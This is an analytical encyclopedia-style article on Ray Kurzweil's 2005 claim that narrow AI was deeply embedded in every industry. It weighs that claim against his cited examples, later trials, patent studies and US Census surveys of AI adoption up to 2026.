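# Kurzweil's claim that narrow AI is already "deeply embedded" in every industry

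## What Kurzweil claimed, and when

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who founded companies in pattern recognition, music synthesis and speech recognition. He is best known for his forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will match human intelligence around 2029 and that a far larger change, which he calls the Singularity, will follow in the 2040s. While defending those forecasts in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) also claimed that "many thousands of AI applications are deeply embedded in the infrastructure of every industry".

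Viking published the book on 22 September 2005. Kurzweil put the sentence in the fifth chapter, on page 264, under the heading "The AI Winter". Most of his evidence is in "A Narrow AI Sampler", a long catalogue of working systems some pages later.

### The passage and its terms

An AI winter is a collapse of funding and business interest in AI. The one Kurzweil had in mind came in the late 1980s and early 1990s, after a boom in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. For example, engineers would interview doctors and write down how they reached a diagnosis. Investors left when the profits failed to appear, and in 2005 Kurzweil was still meeting people who thought AI had never recovered.

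Kurzweil compared them to people who think the internet died in the dot-com bust. He argued that network capacity, the number of servers and the volume of online sales all kept growing through the bust, and that "the same has been true for AI". Anyone can look up those figures for the internet, but the passage gives none for AI, only the sentence about many thousands of applications. He described "a decade and a half of solid advance in adoption" for AI, which puts the start of the recovery at about 1990. An endnote quotes a definition that dates the crash to about 1990–94, with a question mark. The two dates are compatible only if use kept growing while investment and enthusiasm fell, which is what he was trying to establish.

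Kurzweil called these applications narrow AI, which he defined as "artificial intelligence that performs a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence" and does so at human level or better. He used "strong AI" to mean AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in all areas. In the book he sometimes reserved the term for machines that exceed human intelligence, but he also said the era of strong AI begins with the first machines that have a human command of language.

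Any count of narrow AI applications depends on the definition. A pocket calculator qualifies, because arithmetic once required human intelligence, so someone who applied the definition generously could easily count many thousands of applications. The definition also requires human-level performance, but Kurzweil did not always keep to that. His catalogue includes language systems that he described as "not yet at human levels", which a strict count would exclude.

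The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a technique AI once it works. Kurzweil did not use the term in the passage, but he described the effect, saying he had seen throughout forty years in the field that "as soon as an AI technique works, it's no longer considered AI". The technique then becomes a field with its own name, such as speech recognition or data mining. Researchers already often made this complaint. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute had made it to HPCwire (2000) in nearly the same words, including the remark about techniques being "spun off".

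### The 1991 version

Kurzweil was already making this complaint in 1991, when the trade paper Computerworld interviewed him. TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050* reproduces long stretches of the interview. He said it was unfair to claim that AI had not lived up to its promise, because whenever researchers master an area of AI "it ceases to be considered AI". He compared this to a magic trick, which stops being magic once people know how it works. His example was machine vision, by then a $300 million business that people did not think of as AI. He said part of the trouble was that people used "AI" to mean expert systems, which were only a small part of the field.

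He then predicted that by the end of the 1990s, "most software will be intelligent, but it won't necessarily be called AI".

This prediction is bolder than the 2005 sentence in one way, because it concerns the share of all software, not just a number of applications. It is also very hard to score. Kurzweil named no test for intelligent software, and the second half of the prediction rules out the most obvious one, checking what makers call their products, because a 1999 program without an AI label fitted the prediction as well as one with a label. In the 2005 passage, he did not revisit whether most software had become intelligent.

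In the 1991 interview, Kurzweil described systems that could imitate human intelligence "within a narrow domain", such as diagnosing a limited set of illnesses or playing chess, but that "become idiots again" outside it. He thought the remedy was to combine systems so that their areas of competence widened. He had therefore described a route from narrow to general ability fourteen years before the book, but he did not suggest in the interview that the economy rested on AI, a claim he made later.

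### Brooks and James, 2002

Some of the later wording came from Rodney Brooks. Salon's *Flesh, robots and God* (2002) noted that he directed the 230-person Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and chaired his own robotics company. Like Kurzweil, he had a commercial interest in AI's reputation. MIT Technology Review's *Lord of the Robots*, an interview with him that spring, introduced his view that robotics and AI had entered everyday life, though "in less dramatic ways" than earlier visionaries had predicted.

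Kurzweil opens his passage on the AI winter with a quotation from Brooks, which he credits to that interview. Brooks complains of "this stupid myth out there that A.I. has failed" and says that AI is "everywhere around you every second of the day", but people don't notice it. His examples are systems that tune fuel injection in cars, systems that choose airport gates for arriving planes, Microsoft software that guesses when someone is writing a letter, computer-generated crowds in films, and opponents in video games.

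The book also quotes a second remark by Brooks, without a source: "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical". Writers usually trace it to a 2002 article in Wired. It is close to what Kurzweil had told Computerworld eleven years earlier, so he is unlikely to have needed Brooks for the idea. He did take from Brooks the description of AI's failure as a myth and the picture of AI surrounding people without their noticing. But Brooks was listing things that a driver, a passenger or a film-goer might come across. Kurzweil added a count of systems, the reference to industries, and the claim about what would happen if the systems stopped, none of which appear in the quoted remarks.

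In the second exchange of 2002, a quarrel, Geoffrey James called AI a "technological backwater" in Red Herring, a magazine for technology investors, and accused pundits of hyping its business prospects. Techdirt's *AI Back In Fashion* (2002) summarised the article that August and interpreted it as a warning against investing in AI companies. Techdirt itself made an exception for start-ups with a clear and potentially profitable use for the technology.

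James's position was more careful than the word "backwater" suggests. According to Foresight Institute's *Red Herring slams hype in AI claims*, he granted some progress in narrow applications but said "there's been virtually no progress toward achieving generalized AI". Kurzweil had argued that engineers would reach general intelligence by working out how the brain operates and copying it. James responded by citing William Greenough, a brain scientist at the University of Illinois, who thought that people who talked this way greatly underestimated the brain's complexity. Kurzweil was an adviser to the Foresight Institute, so the institute had no reason to make James sound more reasonable than he was.

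Kurzweil replied in an essay titled "A Myopic Perspective on AI", which cited "hundreds of examples" of narrow AI at work in the economy. The examples are a fair answer to "backwater", but they do much less to answer James's main point. The two men disagreed about how much the narrow successes amounted to, but their deeper disagreement was over whether such successes brought general intelligence any closer, and one can accept every example and still hold, with James, that none of them did.

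### From hundreds to many thousands

Three years later, Kurzweil had raised the figure from hundreds to "many thousands". The book has no note for this figure. The closest thing in its notes is the headline of a February 2005 Computerworld article about "a thousand applications" blooming. The headline looks more like a play on a slogan than a count.

Kurzweil explained how his impression had changed. For his first book on AI, in the late 1980s, he had to visit libraries and research centres on three continents to find a few successful systems, and he included nearly every reasonable example he found. For the 2005 book he was "inundated with thousands of compelling examples", and his website was featuring one or more of them almost every day. At one a day, a website collects about 1,100 examples in three years, which may well be where the thousands came from. If so, the number measures how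 many reports of AI systems, including prototypes, reached Kurzweil, and the spread of the web would have raised it even if industry had not changed.

The one market figure he gave suggests slower growth. A 2003 study by Business Communications Company projected that sales of AI applications would grow by 12.2 percent a year from 2002 to 2007. At that rate the market would have grown by about 41 percent between the reply to James and the book. Sales don't measure the number of applications, and he presumably never meant "hundreds of examples" as a total. Still, most of the jump from hundreds to many thousands probably came from a change in what Kurzweil was counting.

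### The four parts of the claim

Taken together with the pages around it, the 2005 sentence makes four assertions, and they could easily have different fates.

One of Kurzweil's claims was that there were many thousands of narrow AI systems, but he did not say what counts as one. A fraud detector that a vendor sells to five hundred banks could count as one system or five hundred.

Kurzweil also claimed that the systems were in "every industry". He used the phrase again in the catalogue, where he wrote that companies in every industry were using AI to manage logistics, detect fraud and search their data. Read literally, this requires only one user in each industry, but "deeply embedded in the infrastructure" requires much more.

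Kurzweil ended his catalogue with its most dramatic claim, that the economy depends on AI. If all the world's AI systems suddenly stopped, he wrote, "our economic infrastructure would grind to a halt". Banks would stop doing business, most transport would be crippled and most communications would fail. He added that this had not been true a decade before, so on his account the economy came to depend on AI between about 1995 and 2005. The number and reach of AI systems do not establish dependence, because a firm can use a program every day and still manage without it, slowly and at some cost, if the program breaks.

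The last part of the claim is that AI is invisible. Kurzweil compared people who ask what happened to AI with visitors to a rain forest who ask where all the species are, while hundreds of them flourish a few dozen metres away. This comparison conflates two cases. People may not know a system exists, as most passengers don't know about the software that picks their gate, or they may know the system well but not think of it as AI, as with machine vision in the 1991 interview. In 1991 Kurzweil claimed only the second, but by 2005, after Brooks, he was claiming both.

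Other writers were making parts of the same claim. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) granted that AI research seemed to have achieved very little after decades of broken promises, but argued that much of it had led to "surprisingly useful and widespread" technologies. A month after Kurzweil's book came out, Robert S. Boyd of the news service Knight Ridder reported that AI was "wired into almost every corner of modern society". By then it was fairly common to say that AI was widespread but went unnoticed, although Boyd qualified his claim with "almost".

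Kurzweil used the claim to argue that AI had not failed in the 1980s. He also used it to support his forecast of strong AI. He expected strong AI to grow out of existing systems as narrow AI continued "to become less narrow" and researchers added what they learned from the brain.

### After 2005

Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, appeared in 2024. A Cato Institute reviewer wrote that narrow AI "today is embedded in a wide range of industries", which seems to echo the 2005 sentence, but did not attribute the words to Kurzweil. The reviewer's claim is also milder, because it covers many industries rather than all of them. The examples given are spam filters, website recommendations and digital assistants such as Siri.

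Kurzweil has more recently described AI's spread through industry as still under way. In a passage on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*, which collects material from 2022 to 2025, he says the technology will drive down the cost of goods in the years ahead "as AI spreads through every industry". This fits awkwardly with his 2005 claim that AI was already deep in the infrastructure of every industry, but it need not contradict it, because he now has more capable systems in mind.

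Many readers will have seen the 2005 sentence in online encyclopedia articles on the history and progress of AI, which reprint it word for word. One article puts it in quotation marks but names Kurzweil only in a footnote, so it reads as a settled fact about the period. The article's next claim is that the field rarely got credit for these successes, and the footnotes for it cite the same page of Kurzweil's book and one other source.

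## The systems he listed and what became of them

Kurzweil's catalogue, "A Narrow AI Sampler", ranges from cruise missiles to soccer. The entries on medicine, business and finance, and manufacturing are the most relevant to his claim about industry and contain 24 examples.

### Sorting the examples

The table sorts the 24 examples by the book's own descriptions, taken at face value. An example counts as routine if many organisations used systems of that kind, or if one system did a sizeable share of a country's work. The middle group holds working systems with a single named user, and products on sale for which the book gives no indication of how many customers used them. The last group holds systems that were still in development or had only been through a trial or demonstration. The count omits the opening remark that companies in every industry were using AI, because that is the claim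 being tested.

| Field | Routine use | One user, or a product on sale | In development, trial or demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 4: heart-trace reading, image diagnosis, data mining for new drugs, FocalPoint (smear tests) | 2: Abbott's automated laboratory, Ohio State's checker for doctors' orders | 4: wearable heart monitor, SRI's knowledge base on disease agents, prostate cancer test, ovarian cancer test |
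| Business and finance | 1: fraud detection | 6: Wal-Mart's stock forecasts, iHex (fraud), Loan Arranger (mortgages), SONAR (market surveillance), Ascent's airport planner, Gulf War logistics | 1: self-repairing software |
| Manufacturing | 2: factory planning, robots with machine vision | 1: head and eye tracking | 3: Seegrid's self-guiding carts, a self-driving vehicle, search-and-rescue robots |
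| Total | 7 | 9 | 8 |

Some placements are debatable. FocalPoint, for example, came from one vendor and is in the first column only because it handled about a tenth of American smear tests. But moving an entry or two would still leave about a third of the examples not yet in regular use. Kurzweil closed the catalogue by remarking that most of its contents had been research projects ten to fifteen years earlier, but eight of the examples in these three fields were still research projects when he wrote.

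The table's 24 entries are a poor guide to the total number of systems, because one of them, fraud detection, must have covered a great many programs. The table is more useful for judging the quality of the evidence. Kurzweil gave a figure for use for only one of the seven routine entries, FocalPoint. Much of the rest came from company announcements and the business press. The statement that six researchers in Abbott's new laboratory matched two hundred in its older ones was Abbott's own, and Kurzweil took it from the same magazine article as the Wal-Mart example. He also had a stake in two of the unfinished projects, the heart monitor and Seegrid, and disclosed both. He made at least one error, giving the self-driving vehicle's starting point as Washington, D.C., when the press release in his endnote gives it as Pittsburgh.

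### Heart traces and smear tests

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. A program that reads one measures the size and timing of the waves, compares them with patterns typical of known disorders, and prints a suggested diagnosis. Kurzweil wrote that a patient's doctor was "likely to receive an automated diagnosis". He cited no study of how often the programs were right, and the endnote at that point concerns his own company's heart monitor. Because ECGs are among the most common medical tests, the example is good evidence that narrow AI is widely used in medicine. It is weaker evidence that doctors depend on it, since the program sends its reading to a doctor, and a doctor trained to read ECGs can do so without the program.

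FocalPoint allows a better test because researchers later evaluated it in a large trial. The system searches cervical screening slides for abnormal cells. Its developers at TriPath Imaging first interviewed pathologists about the criteria they used, and the program then learned from observations of selected experts at work.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared computer-assisted reading with manual reading on samples from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester. It tested a later version of FocalPoint and a rival system, both of which picked out the suspicious parts of a slide for a human screener to examine. Staff read 48,271 of the slides both ways, so the researchers could see what each method missed. Across the two systems combined, assisted reading was 8 percent less sensitive to moderate or severe precancerous changes. Screeners read 60 to 80 percent more slides a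 day with it, but the cost of finding each case was almost the same, and the researchers advised against adopting it.

In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the abnormal cells to the screener, who failed to recognise them. FocalPoint also set aside 22 percent of slides as needing no human review, and these contained only 3.1 percent of the serious cases detected. It therefore did well at sorting slides on its own, although people working with the machines did slightly worse than people working without them. The trial supports Kurzweil's description of a useful working system, but it also suggests that a laboratory with enough trained staff could have carried on without it.

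### The "100% accurate" cancer test

The ovarian cancer test fared much worse. Kurzweil quoted its lead developer, Emanuel Petricoin, who called it "an astonishing 100% accurate in detecting cancer".

The test looked for protein patterns in blood. Technicians put each sample on a coated slide and hit it with a laser, which released charged proteins. An instrument timed their flight down a tube to calculate their mass-to-charge ratios, producing a spectrum of 15,154 readings per sample. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding, then searched for a small set of readings that separated women with cancer from healthy women. It started with 1,500 candidate sets of 5 to 20 readings and scored each by how well it grouped the samples. It then combined pieces of the best sets to make new ones, and repeated this for 250 generations.

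Petricoin's team developed the pattern on 50 samples from women with cancer and 50 from healthy women, then tested it on 50 more of each. It correctly identified all 50 cancers and 47 of the 50 healthy samples, so the "100%" applies only to the cancers. At the same error rate, the test would give about 600 false alarms for every 10,000 healthy women, a serious drawback in screening for a rare disease.

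The larger problem was that the result did not hold up. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, reanalysed three sets of data that Petricoin's team had published. The readings that separated the cancer samples from the healthy ones in the second set failed to do so in the third, although both experiments used the same type of slide. In the third set, they could separate the two groups perfectly using two readings from a region of the spectrum that contains only noise. Cancer cannot cause a difference there, so the laboratory had probably processed the two groups differently, and the algorithm may have learned to detect the processing. They praised the original team for releasing the data, which made the check possible. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) later answered a rebuttal in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*.

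Correlogic Systems, whose president was a co-author of the original study, tried to sell a test of this kind under the name OvaCheck. In July 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration told the company that the software was a medical device and needed approval before sale (*Letter to Correlogic Systems, Inc*, 2004). According to The Gray Sheet's *Correlogic's OvaCheck*, the company had planned a national launch through two large laboratory chains but pulled back. It later won European clearance for a version that measured eight proteins. The *Asset Purchase Agreement* for its ovarian cancer business records that Correlogic filed for bankruptcy in July 2010. The diagnostics company Vermillion (2011) announced in December 2011 that it had bought the business for $435,000. BioCentury's *Correlogic, Vermillion deal* still described OvaCheck as a development-stage product.

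Kurzweil could have known about the early part of this. The reanalysis appeared about twenty months before his book, and the FDA's letter came fourteen months before it, but for this test he cited only reports from 2002.

### Market surveillance and military logistics

SONAR is one of the best-documented systems in the catalogue. Kurzweil wrote that the NASDAQ stock market used it to watch for fraud and insider trading, and that it had led to more than 180 referrals to the US authorities by the end of 2003. The user was actually NASD, the body that regulated the market. The figure comes from a press release by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had given SONAR an award. The release gives the number as 180 "to date", and Kurzweil's endnote dates it to July 2003.

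*The NASD Securities Observation, News Analysis & Regulation System (SONAR)*, a conference paper by the system's developers (Goldberg, Kirkland and colleagues, 2003), describes how it worked. SONAR processed some 10,000 news stories and company filings a day, using hand-written rules to pick out events such as mergers. It matched these events to unusual movements in the price and trading volume of 25,000 securities. A statistical formula then combined the evidence into a score between 0 and 1 for each security each day. SONAR was a "learning program" in the sense that its developers had fitted the weights in the formula to training data. High scores produced 50 to 60 alerts a day, and human analysts decided what to do about them.

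SONAR had been running since December 2001, so by July 2003 it had probably produced more than 20,000 alerts, of which fewer than 1% can have led to a referral. The referral rate is a harsh measure, since NASD also disciplined brokers itself, and too few alerts are worse than too many in a surveillance system. NASD told the AAAI that SONAR was three times as accurate as its predecessor, which dated from 1988, and at least halved the time people spent on each review. These are NASD's own figures, but they describe a real improvement.

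Kurzweil made his largest claim, with the least documentation, about logistics. Ascent Technology, a company founded by the former head of MIT's AI laboratory, Patrick Winston, won its first contract to help manage supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. Such software searches possible schedules for one that gets people and equipment to the right places with the least waste. Kurzweil wrote that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that such systems had saved more than the government had spent on AI research over several decades. He gave no source and no figures for the savings or the spending. Any estimate of the savings depends on a guess about what the same operation would have cost without the software, and DARPA, as a major funder of AI research, had a reason to guess high. The claim may be right, but it would show only that AI was valuable to one very large customer, not that it was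 embedded in every industry.

### Looking for the "many thousands"

Neither of the two endnotes near the start of the catalogue lists applications, though they are the natural places to look for a list or a count. Endnote 180 describes Kurzweil's website, which offered hundreds of articles by "big thinkers" and a free newsletter. Endnote 181 only gives the reference for the Business Communications Company forecast, by John Gosney.

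The forecast put sales at $21 billion in 2007, with growth of 12.2 percent a year, which implies sales of about $11.8 billion in 2002 (21 ÷ 1.122⁵). At that rate, sales double about every six years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.122). This is healthy growth for an industry that many people believed had died, and it supports Kurzweil's view that it had not.

Estimating the number of systems from sales requires guessing the average price. In a year, $11.8 billion would buy 11,800 systems at an average of $1 million each, or 118 at $100 million. Most systems surely cost far less than $100 million, so "many thousands" is quite plausible. But sales figures leave out programs that firms wrote for themselves, and sales can grow because prices rise or sellers relabel old products.

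Market forecasts for AI also had a poor record. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, noted that a predicted $4 billion market for expert systems had turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller. Even figures for past years could be unreliable. In a trade newsletter's review of 1989, *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?*, Cutter Information Corp. admitted to "a less than scientific methodology", which was mostly asking vendors about their own sales and customers. Gosney may have used a better method, but Kurzweil did not explain how the forecast was made.

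### How many systems lasted

Gill mainly asked what had happened to the first commercial expert systems. The study started from a 1987 catalogue of applications, similar to the sampler, and traced an important subset of them by telephone. Between 1987 and 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive.

The reasons were mostly managerial. Gill found that the short-lived systems, some of which were gone within five years, had not generally missed their technical or economic targets. In some companies users never accepted the system, and in others the developers left, nobody managed the move from building it to maintaining it, or the company's priorities changed.

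A list of successes can't show how often AI systems succeed, because that requires counting all the systems that firms tried, including the ones nobody wrote about. Kurzweil gathered his examples largely from news reports and announcements, and companies announce a system when they launch it but seldom when they stop using it. The 1987 catalogue was a long list of AI systems in use, with no hint that most of them would soon be gone.

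Gill's figure of one-third should not be applied to the systems of 2005, which used different methods and ran on much better computers. A high rate of abandonment also does not rule out growth, because firms may have been adopting new systems faster than they dropped old ones. The AAAI's annual conference on applications, which until 1997 accepted only systems in use, provides a little evidence on this. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, counted 30 papers there in 1989, 16 in 1993 and 18 in 1996. These counts look nothing like the "solid advance" that Kurzweil dated from about 1990. But they are a weak measure of growth, since organisers decide how many papers to accept and most firms have no reason to submit one.

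In Kurzweil's favour, Senator also describes how expert systems mostly disappeared as separate products while makers of ordinary business software adopted their methods. Oracle and other database companies, for example, added rule processing to their products. A survey that follows individual systems, as Gill's did, would count a system as abandoned even if its technique had moved into more widely used software.

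### What would have stopped

Nobody has tested Kurzweil's claim that the economy would stop without AI, but his examples suggest what a bank, an airline and a telephone network would have lost in 2005.

A bank would have lost its fraud detectors, its automated loan decisions and the voice systems that answered its telephones. Loan officers could have gone back to judging applications. Simple rules, such as a daily spending limit, would have stopped some fraud but annoyed many honest customers. The telephones might have been the worst problem, because companies with voice systems reported needing up to 80 percent fewer human agents, and the remaining staff could not have handled all the calls. The bank would have been slower and lost more to fraud, but it could still have opened, because ordinary database software kept the accounts and moved the money.

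At an airline, the main loss would have been in planning. Kurzweil reported that Ascent's software, which assigns gates, equipment and staff, raised productivity by about 30 percent at the airports that used it. Without it, the same staff would have done about 23 percent less work, enough to cause long delays and cancelled flights at a busy airport while planners drew up schedules by hand. Bookings would have continued because, as Senator points out, the core technology that lets several agents handle one reservation over several days is a database, not AI.

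The case for the telephone network is the weakest. The catalogue lists Verizon's automated customer service and some army prototypes of a network that configures itself, but nothing that connects an ordinary call, which telephone exchanges did with conventional switching software. Without AI, engineers would have had more trouble finding faults and fraud, and callers would have waited longer for customer service, but most calls would have gone through.

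Much of the AI sat inside other programs, so its sudden failure could have stopped them too. Henry Goldberg, who led the SONAR team, told the AAAI that most of the system was standard data management. He borrowed Winston's comparison of AI to the raisins in raisin bread, a small part of the loaf but essential to it. If a bank's payment software ran a fraud model before approving each transaction, a sudden failure of the model could have blocked every payment until engineers removed the check. A few days of serious disruption are therefore believable, but a firm that could recover by removing the AI did not depend on it in the way Kurzweil meant.

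Kurzweil could defend the claim by counting nearly all software as AI, which his broad definition almost allows. The economy of 2005 would certainly have stopped without computers, but so would the economy of 1995, and he dated the dependence to the decade after that. If AI means only programs such as fraud models and schedulers, his dates make sense, but banks and telephones would have kept working without them.

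## What surveys and patent records show

Determining whether AI was in every industry requires data on the whole economy, which Kurzweil's catalogue does not provide. Nobody seems to have surveyed firms about AI on that scale in 2005, so the nearest evidence comes from patents, which researchers can classify years later.

### Patents around 2005

In *Inventing AI*, a study for the US patent office, Toole, Pairolero and colleagues (2020) looked for AI in American patents and applications published from 1976 to 2018. They defined AI as eight technologies: machine learning, evolutionary computation, natural language processing, speech, vision, knowledge processing, planning and control, and AI hardware. For each technology, they trained a neural network on patents that clearly did or did not involve it, then used the network to classify all the remaining documents by their abstracts, legal claims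 and citations. This method could count an invention as AI even if the inventor never used the term, so it suits Kurzweil's claim, which covers AI that goes by other names.

IPWatchdog's *USPTO Releases Benchmark Study on the Artificial Intelligence Patent Landscape* (2020) reports that patent applications with AI content rose from 30,000 in 2002 to more than 60,000 in 2018, or from 9 percent of all applications to nearly 16 percent. In 2005 the share was probably around 10 percent.

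The team measured how widely AI had spread by using the patent system's own subject headings, about 600 subclasses with titles such as vehicle wheels. A subclass counted as containing AI in a given year if it had at least two AI patents that year. Gin (2020) reported that the share of subclasses meeting this threshold rose from about 9 percent in 1976 to over 42 percent in 2018. Toole and colleagues plot 2005 on a chart without giving a number, but the trend was rising, so the share that year was presumably below 42 percent. With a threshold of roughly ten patents instead of two, even the 2018 share falls to 21.7 percent.

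Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, got a much higher figure using the patent office's classification. They used 136 broader classes and counted every heading on a patent, whereas Toole's team counted only the main one. For example, a patent for a program that schedules farm machinery might have computing as its main heading and agriculture as a secondary one. On this count, AI appeared in 70 to 90 percent of the classes between 1990 and 2019, a period that includes 2005. "Every industry" is therefore nearly right if one patent with a secondary link to a field is enough to count that field, but clearly wrong if each field needs several AI inventions of its own.

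The definition of AI matters even more than the counting rule. Hötte and colleagues compared four ways of identifying AI patents granted from 1990 to 2019. A search for AI terms in the text found 67,187, while the patent office's method found 595,047. All four methods agreed on fewer than 1.5 percent of the patents that any of them found.

The gap between those two totals gives Kurzweil some support, since it suggests that most AI patents do not use the vocabulary of AI. But much of the gap probably comes from the patent office's broad definition of AI. Its largest category was planning and control, with about five times as many documents as machine learning, and the examples used to train that classifier came partly from a heading for administration and management. The patent office's classifier also made mistakes in both directions. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial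 intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, built a better one and checked by hand a sample of documents on which the two disagreed. In that sample, only half of the documents that the old classifier had labelled AI were AI, and it had found only 21 percent of the true cases. Its overall record was better, because the sample consisted of hard cases.

ISED's *International Importance of Intellectual Property in Artificial Intelligence*, a Canadian government publication, has a much smaller count but does give a figure for 2005 of 1,874 patented AI inventions internationally. Its annual figures from 1998 to 2005 add up to about 12,200. Even a narrow definition therefore yields many thousands of AI inventions, though a patent does not show that anyone used the invention.

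The patent counts do not show the steady rise that Kurzweil described when he dated AI's "solid advance" from about 1990. The Canadian figures grew by about 6 percent a year from 1998 to 2005, and most of the increase came in 2002. Hötte and colleagues found a slowdown from 1990 to the early 2000s with all four of their methods, and strong growth only from around 2010. However, patenting also slowed in many other fields in the early 2000s, and a slowdown in patents does not rule out faster adoption, since firms can take up existing techniques while inventors produce fewer new ones.

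Patents also have a basic weakness as evidence about industries, because they record who invented something, not who uses it. Patent records omit a bank that buys a fraud detector but include a company that patents an idea and never uses it.

### The first large survey of firms

The earliest large, representative survey of AI use in American firms covers 2017, twelve years after Kurzweil's book. The US Census Bureau sent it to 850,000 firms, and 69 percent replied. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses the answers on five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. The paper weights the sample to represent more than four million firms.

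Only 5.8 percent of firms used any of the five AI technologies in producing goods or services. Machine learning was the most common, at 2.9 percent. Manufacturing and information had the highest rates of use, at about 12 percent each, while construction and retail had about 4 percent. But every sector had some users, so AI was in every industry by 2017 on the most literal reading.

Heavy use was rare, though: only 2.2 percent of firms used AI in more than a quarter of their production.

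Many of Kurzweil's examples came from finance and medicine. Finance, insurance and real estate together had a rate below 6 percent, while the rate was above 23 percent in medical and diagnostic laboratories and 19 percent in doctors' offices. Voice recognition was especially common in health care, so dictation software may explain much of the rate in doctors' offices.

The low rate in finance may partly reflect what the Bureau asked. Its list of technologies omitted hand-written rules and scheduling programs, which are prominent in Kurzweil's catalogue. A bank also might not have counted a fraud detector as part of "producing" a service. The survey therefore probably undercounts narrow AI as he defined it. Even so, a rate of 5.8 percent in 2017 makes it unlikely that most firms were using AI in 2005, unless a great many had since stopped.

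The adoption rate is higher when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. On that basis, the 2017 figure was 18.2 percent, because most firms with more than 5,000 employees used some AI. According to Federal Reserve tables reported by TechInformed, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but have 56.2 percent of the employment. If these were the only firms using AI, the adoption rate would be 0.9 percent unweighted and 56.2 percent weighted.

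Employment weighting is probably the fairer test of Kurzweil's claim, because an industry's infrastructure consists largely of its big firms. But it can exaggerate AI adoption, since a retailer with 100,000 employees counts in full even if only one team of analysts uses AI.

### The Census Bureau's current series

Since September 2023 the Census Bureau has asked about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The sample has about 1.2 million businesses in six panels (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026), and each panel answers every twelve weeks. The Bureau originally asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7 percent said yes at the start and about 10 percent by late 2025.

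In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to ask about AI in "any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to about 17 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the wording rather than a surge in use. Firms could now count AI they used in marketing, administration or finance.

AI use has kept growing under the new wording, from 17.3 percent of firms in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The newest rate comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

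Sectors still differ widely in their use of AI. The table lists the 2017 rates alongside rates for early May 2026 from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The survey questions differed between the two years, so the columns are better for comparing sectors within a year than for measuring growth.

| Sector | 2017: five technologies, in production | May 2026: any AI, in any business function |
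|---|---|---|
| All firms | 5.8% | 19.8% |
| Information | about 12% | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | below 6% (includes real estate) | 33.9% |
| Retail | about 4% | about 14% |

The adoption rate also depends on how firms are counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, used a longer questionnaire that the Bureau ran from November 2025 to January 2026. It puts adoption at 18 percent of firms, but 32 percent when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the unweighted rate was 50 to 60 percent. Depending on which figure is cited, the same survey could be used to support or dispute the claim that AI is now normal in American business.

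None of these rates can confirm a claim about 2005. The series began less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and much of what firms now report is generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Bonney and colleagues found that workers mostly used it for writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Kurzweil listed fraud detectors and factory planners, and a firm's adoption of a chatbot in 2025 does not show whether its industry depended on such systems twenty years earlier. The 3.7 percent rate from September 2023 is a little more useful because it comes from before most firms had taken up generative AI, and it is very low for a technology that was supposedly deeply embedded in every industry eighteen years earlier.

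A change of wording in October 2026 created another break in the series. In September an executive order had made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's name for AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) quotes the Bureau's notice that it changed the survey's wording because of the order, starting with the collection that began on 19 October. The Bureau now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. It planned to publish the first results from the new wording on 5 November, so the rates above all come from questions about "Artificial Intelligence".

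The examples in the question also changed. The November 2025 version listed techniques such as machine learning and voice recognition. The new one lists uses, including forecasting, pricing and computer vision for quality control, which are much closer to Kurzweil's examples. Some managers who did not recognise their own software in the old list may recognise it in this one, but the new name may confuse others. If the rate rises or falls, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

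### How deep the use goes

Adoption rates count a firm that occasionally drafts advertisements with AI the same as one that could not operate without it. The longer Census questionnaire gives some idea of how deeply firms use AI, because it covers 15 business functions, such as marketing, human resources and research. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer functions, most often in sales and marketing.

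The same pattern appears among workers. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. But fewer than 3 percent of individual tasks are done with AI by more than half of the workers. In the occupations where AI use is most common, nearly everyone uses it, but for different parts of the job.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI, far above the Census rate. The St. Louis Fed attributes much of the difference to how the answers were weighted. Yet nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5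 hours a week.

The Census results on employment are similar. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over six months. Of the answers, 95.7 percent were "no change", and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

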